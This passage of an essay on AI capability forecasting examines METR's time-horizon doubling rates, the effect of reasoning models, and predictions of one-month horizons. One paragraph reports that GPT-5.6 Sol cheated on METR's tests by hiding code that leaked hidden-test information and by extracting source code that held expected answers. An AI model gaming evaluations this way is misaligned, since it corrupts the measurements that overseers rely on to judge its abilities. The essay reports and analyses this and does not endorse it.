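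But the flat stretch probably doesn't explain the speed-up. METR's published horizons track the models' ability scores so closely (R² = 0.996) that a change of slope on its graph mostly reflects a change in how fast ability grew, even if the horizons in minutes aren't quite right. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth. The Capabilities Index, which doesn't use human task times, shows the same rise among non-reasoning models in 2024.

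### Reasoning or the training that came with it?

Epoch acknowledges that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean. Over the same few months, companies began using more reinforcement learning, and models began writing long chains of thought and using more computation to answer each question. A model on the reasoning trend line usually has all three features, so comparing the two lines can't separate their effects.

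Long chains of thought don't seem to be the whole cause of the faster trend, because progress also sped up among non-reasoning models and did not speed up among reasoning models on WeirdML. Training aimed at particular kinds of task would explain the WeirdML result, and METR gives the same explanation for the growth in time horizons. If that explanation is right, o1-preview was an early product of a broader change in training, and the speed-up should be largest on the kinds of task that companies train for.

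The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. One commenter in a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* expects models to keep improving faster on well-defined tasks than on realistic ones for this reason. The commenter also reports a growing gap between models' performance on well-defined tasks and their performance on METR's own code.

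METR's data offer some evidence against the idea that progress was faster on tidier tasks. Kwa and colleagues divided their tasks into a messier half and a tidier half, and on tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. But a program scores even the messier tasks, so the comparison leaves out work that can't be scored automatically, where reinforcement learning should help least.

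## What the faster trend meant for forecasts

A change in the doubling time matters most for long-range forecasts, because they extend the trend over many doublings. METR forecasts when a model will reach a 50% time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours.

Kwa, West and colleagues gave two reasons for the one-month threshold in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper. The first was the researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most experts who have a month to work would also surpass people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The second was that new employees start to be useful after roughly a month, so a model with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. But Ngo was describing an AI with general abilities, and METR's forecast covers only software tasks.

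If the long-run trend continued, models would reach the threshold between late 2028 and early 2031 (80% interval), most likely around late 2029. If the 2024–2025 trend continued, there would be a 50% chance of reaching it in 2027 or early 2028. Kwa and colleagues calculated these ranges by varying their data 10,000 times, for example by resampling the tasks and models or adding noise to the human times. The ranges therefore cover only uncertainty about the past trend. Most of the researchers' uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work.

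### Projecting from o1-preview

A projection from o1-preview alone gives similar dates. A month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, about 455 times o1-preview's original 22-minute horizon, or 8.8 doublings. At 212 days per doubling, that takes about 1,870 days from the model's release in September 2024, reaching a one-month horizon in October 2029. At 104 days per doubling, it takes about 920 days, until March 2027.

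The starting value matters much less than the doubling time. If o1-preview's true horizon was 11 minutes rather than 22, one extra doubling is needed, which adds 212 days at the slow rate or 104 at the fast one. METR's revision from 22 minutes to 19 adds about six weeks at the slow rate or three at the fast one. An error by a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler considered, would move the slow projection by about eight months, while switching between the two doubling times moves it by more than two and a half years.

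Later measurements make it possible to check both rates:

| Model | Released | Predicted at 212 days | Predicted at 104 days | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 hours | 11 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 2.4 hours | 17 hours | likely at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 3.1 hours | 28 hours | 11.3 hours |

The slow rate was clearly wrong for this period. All three models had horizons at least three and a half times as long as it predicted, and the revised tasks don't explain the difference. On those tasks, o1-preview has a horizon of 19 minutes, which lowers the April predictions to 2.1 and 14 hours.

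The fast rate predicted the first two models well, but they were the best of their time. METR put GPT-5.4, from March 2026, at 5.7 hours, between the two predictions. Estimates of time horizons this long are also very uncertain. The estimate for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound because of METR's warning about values above 16 hours, which it added the same day as the estimate.

The 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is poor evidence of a slowdown for a different reason. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on its standard setup. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR found that the estimate depended heavily on how it scored such runs. Counting them as failures gives a shorter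 horizon than counting them as successes.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reduced his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He did so even though he estimated, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might already have produced an 8-hour horizon, but GPT-5's was a little over 2 hours.

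Greenblatt thought the growth in 2025 might reflect a single jump when o3 came out, and expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. That would give a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes, the same doubling time gives a horizon of about 10 hours in April 2026, when METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

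Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a similar mistake a few months later, in January 2026. Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The best model in January had a horizon of about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised that figure slightly in case the trend had sped up.

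Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. For the best horizon to be only 24 hours in December, the next doubling would have to take almost 11 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. Reaching that from Opus 4.6 would require a doubling about every 107 days, almost exactly the fast rate.

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Cotra didn't take the exact number literally. As more direct evidence, the model solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks estimated to take people longer than 8 hours at least some of the time.

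*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week. If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low. That is also well short of 100 hours, so the March forecast may turn out too high.

Cotra also questions whether time horizons make sense for much longer tasks. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project is easier to divide, and a project that takes years almost always consists of smaller pieces. If an AI could do 80-hour tasks reliably, teams of AI agents might be able to work on projects of any size, and a one-month horizon would no longer be an important threshold.

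Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project well enough for workers who don't understand the whole might take two months. A commenter on Greenblatt's post similarly objects that being able to do every part of a task doesn't mean knowing what the parts are.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Other forecasters accepted that progress had sped up but expected it to slow again. The early-2026 LessWrong post about the rising cost of reinforcement learning predicted a slowdown that year, but none has appeared so far. The cost argument could still be right if companies have taken longer than predicted to reach the limit.

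In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani made a mathematical case for a slowdown. They fitted METR's original data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. Growth is steepest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and slows from there. They estimated that the inflection point had passed on 6 June 2025.

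The sigmoid fitted the 15 leading models in the data much better than METR's exponential curve, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. A 10-minute error on GPT-5 therefore counts as much as a 10-minute error on GPT-2, whose horizon was 2 seconds, so the newest models largely determine which curve looks better. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They tested both curves only on the data used to fit them.

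The sigmoid's ceiling turned out to be far too low. On the original tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5's was 138 minutes in August. The curve fits the data to within about 5 minutes on average, so its value in June must be roughly between those two, and its ceiling is twice that, between 3 and 5 hours. METR published its estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in the same month as the paper. The revised tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, too little to explain the gap.

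Ge and colleagues' second model is more relevant to o1-preview, because it separates the effect of reasoning from the rest of a model's ability:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, which is zero for non-reasoning models. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each ability contributes. Each ability follows its own sigmoid over time. Because the two multiply, reasoning can keep the time horizon growing quickly after base ability levels off, and the result can look like one steady exponential. On this view, fast growth continues only if a new advance arrives each time the last one levels off.

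The model's inflection point for base ability falls on 21 November 2024, about two months after o1-preview's release, and the one for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026. The first date has little support, because the last model in the data that was definitely not a reasoning model came out in October 2024. Every later model is a reasoning model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. The data therefore can't show directly whether base ability levelled off after that.

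The second date gives a clearer test of the model, which stays close to METR's long-run projection until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. The newest AI model in the data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025. Doubling that every 212 days gives about 6 hours for early July. Mythos Preview had passed that by April, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a week is several times longer. A sigmoid's percentage growth rate has halved by its inflection point, so doubling times should also have been getting longer by mid-2026, but METR's November figures show no sign of that.

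These failures don't rule out an S-curve with a later inflection point. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they left open whether another breakthrough would follow reasoning. METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in data from the early part of such a curve can produce very different estimates of its ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason not to trust the dates in the paper, but it also means that METR's data can't show when a slowdown will come.

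### The research speed-up

By November 2026, forecasters also had evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the findings led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. They also put progress several months ahead of "AI 2027", an influential scenario in which AI development keeps getting faster.

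METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

Reasoning models became standard during that comparison period, so this would be a speed-up on top of the one people attribute to them. If it continues, the argument that reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost matters less to forecasts, because progress could stay fast after the boost ran out.

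In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argues that simply extrapolating a compounding speed-up would predict superintelligence within a year. That is a much larger extrapolation than extending METR's graph by two doublings. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence behind it, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

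In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues expected AI research to be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon. By November the best models had reached that range, but METR's graph doesn't show horizons growing twice as fast. A doubling time calculated from several releases would be slow to reflect a recent change, and Anthropic's rate of progress could differ from the industry's.

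### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's updated results on 20 November 2026, using a new suite with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, so the fast trend does not seem to be a product of the old tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away, and at this rate a model would reach it around the middle of 2027. That is a few months later than the fast projection from o1-preview and more than two years earlier than the slow one.

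The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and even then experts may disagree.

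Applying METR's trend to other work requires two assumptions, one about the length of the horizon and one about its growth rate. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon that is shorter by a constant factor would delay a forecast without changing the growth rate. For example, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimated horizons are 33 times longer. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that gap would put real work about a year and a half behind the benchmark.

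A difference in growth rates would matter much more. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted. Four months is a short period, and usage data may partly reflect which tasks staff choose to give the models. But if the gap is widening, no fixed adjustment to METR's figures will correctly predict when models can do real work of a given length.

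METR has found similar exponential growth in several areas outside software, which supports applying the trend to other work that a computer can check. The November results show that current models are weak at judgement, but they don't show how fast models are improving at it. This is a particular problem for forecasts about AI research, because replacing the best researchers would require models to choose which experiments are worth running. Models can already make researchers faster by writing code and running experiments, as METR found at Anthropic.
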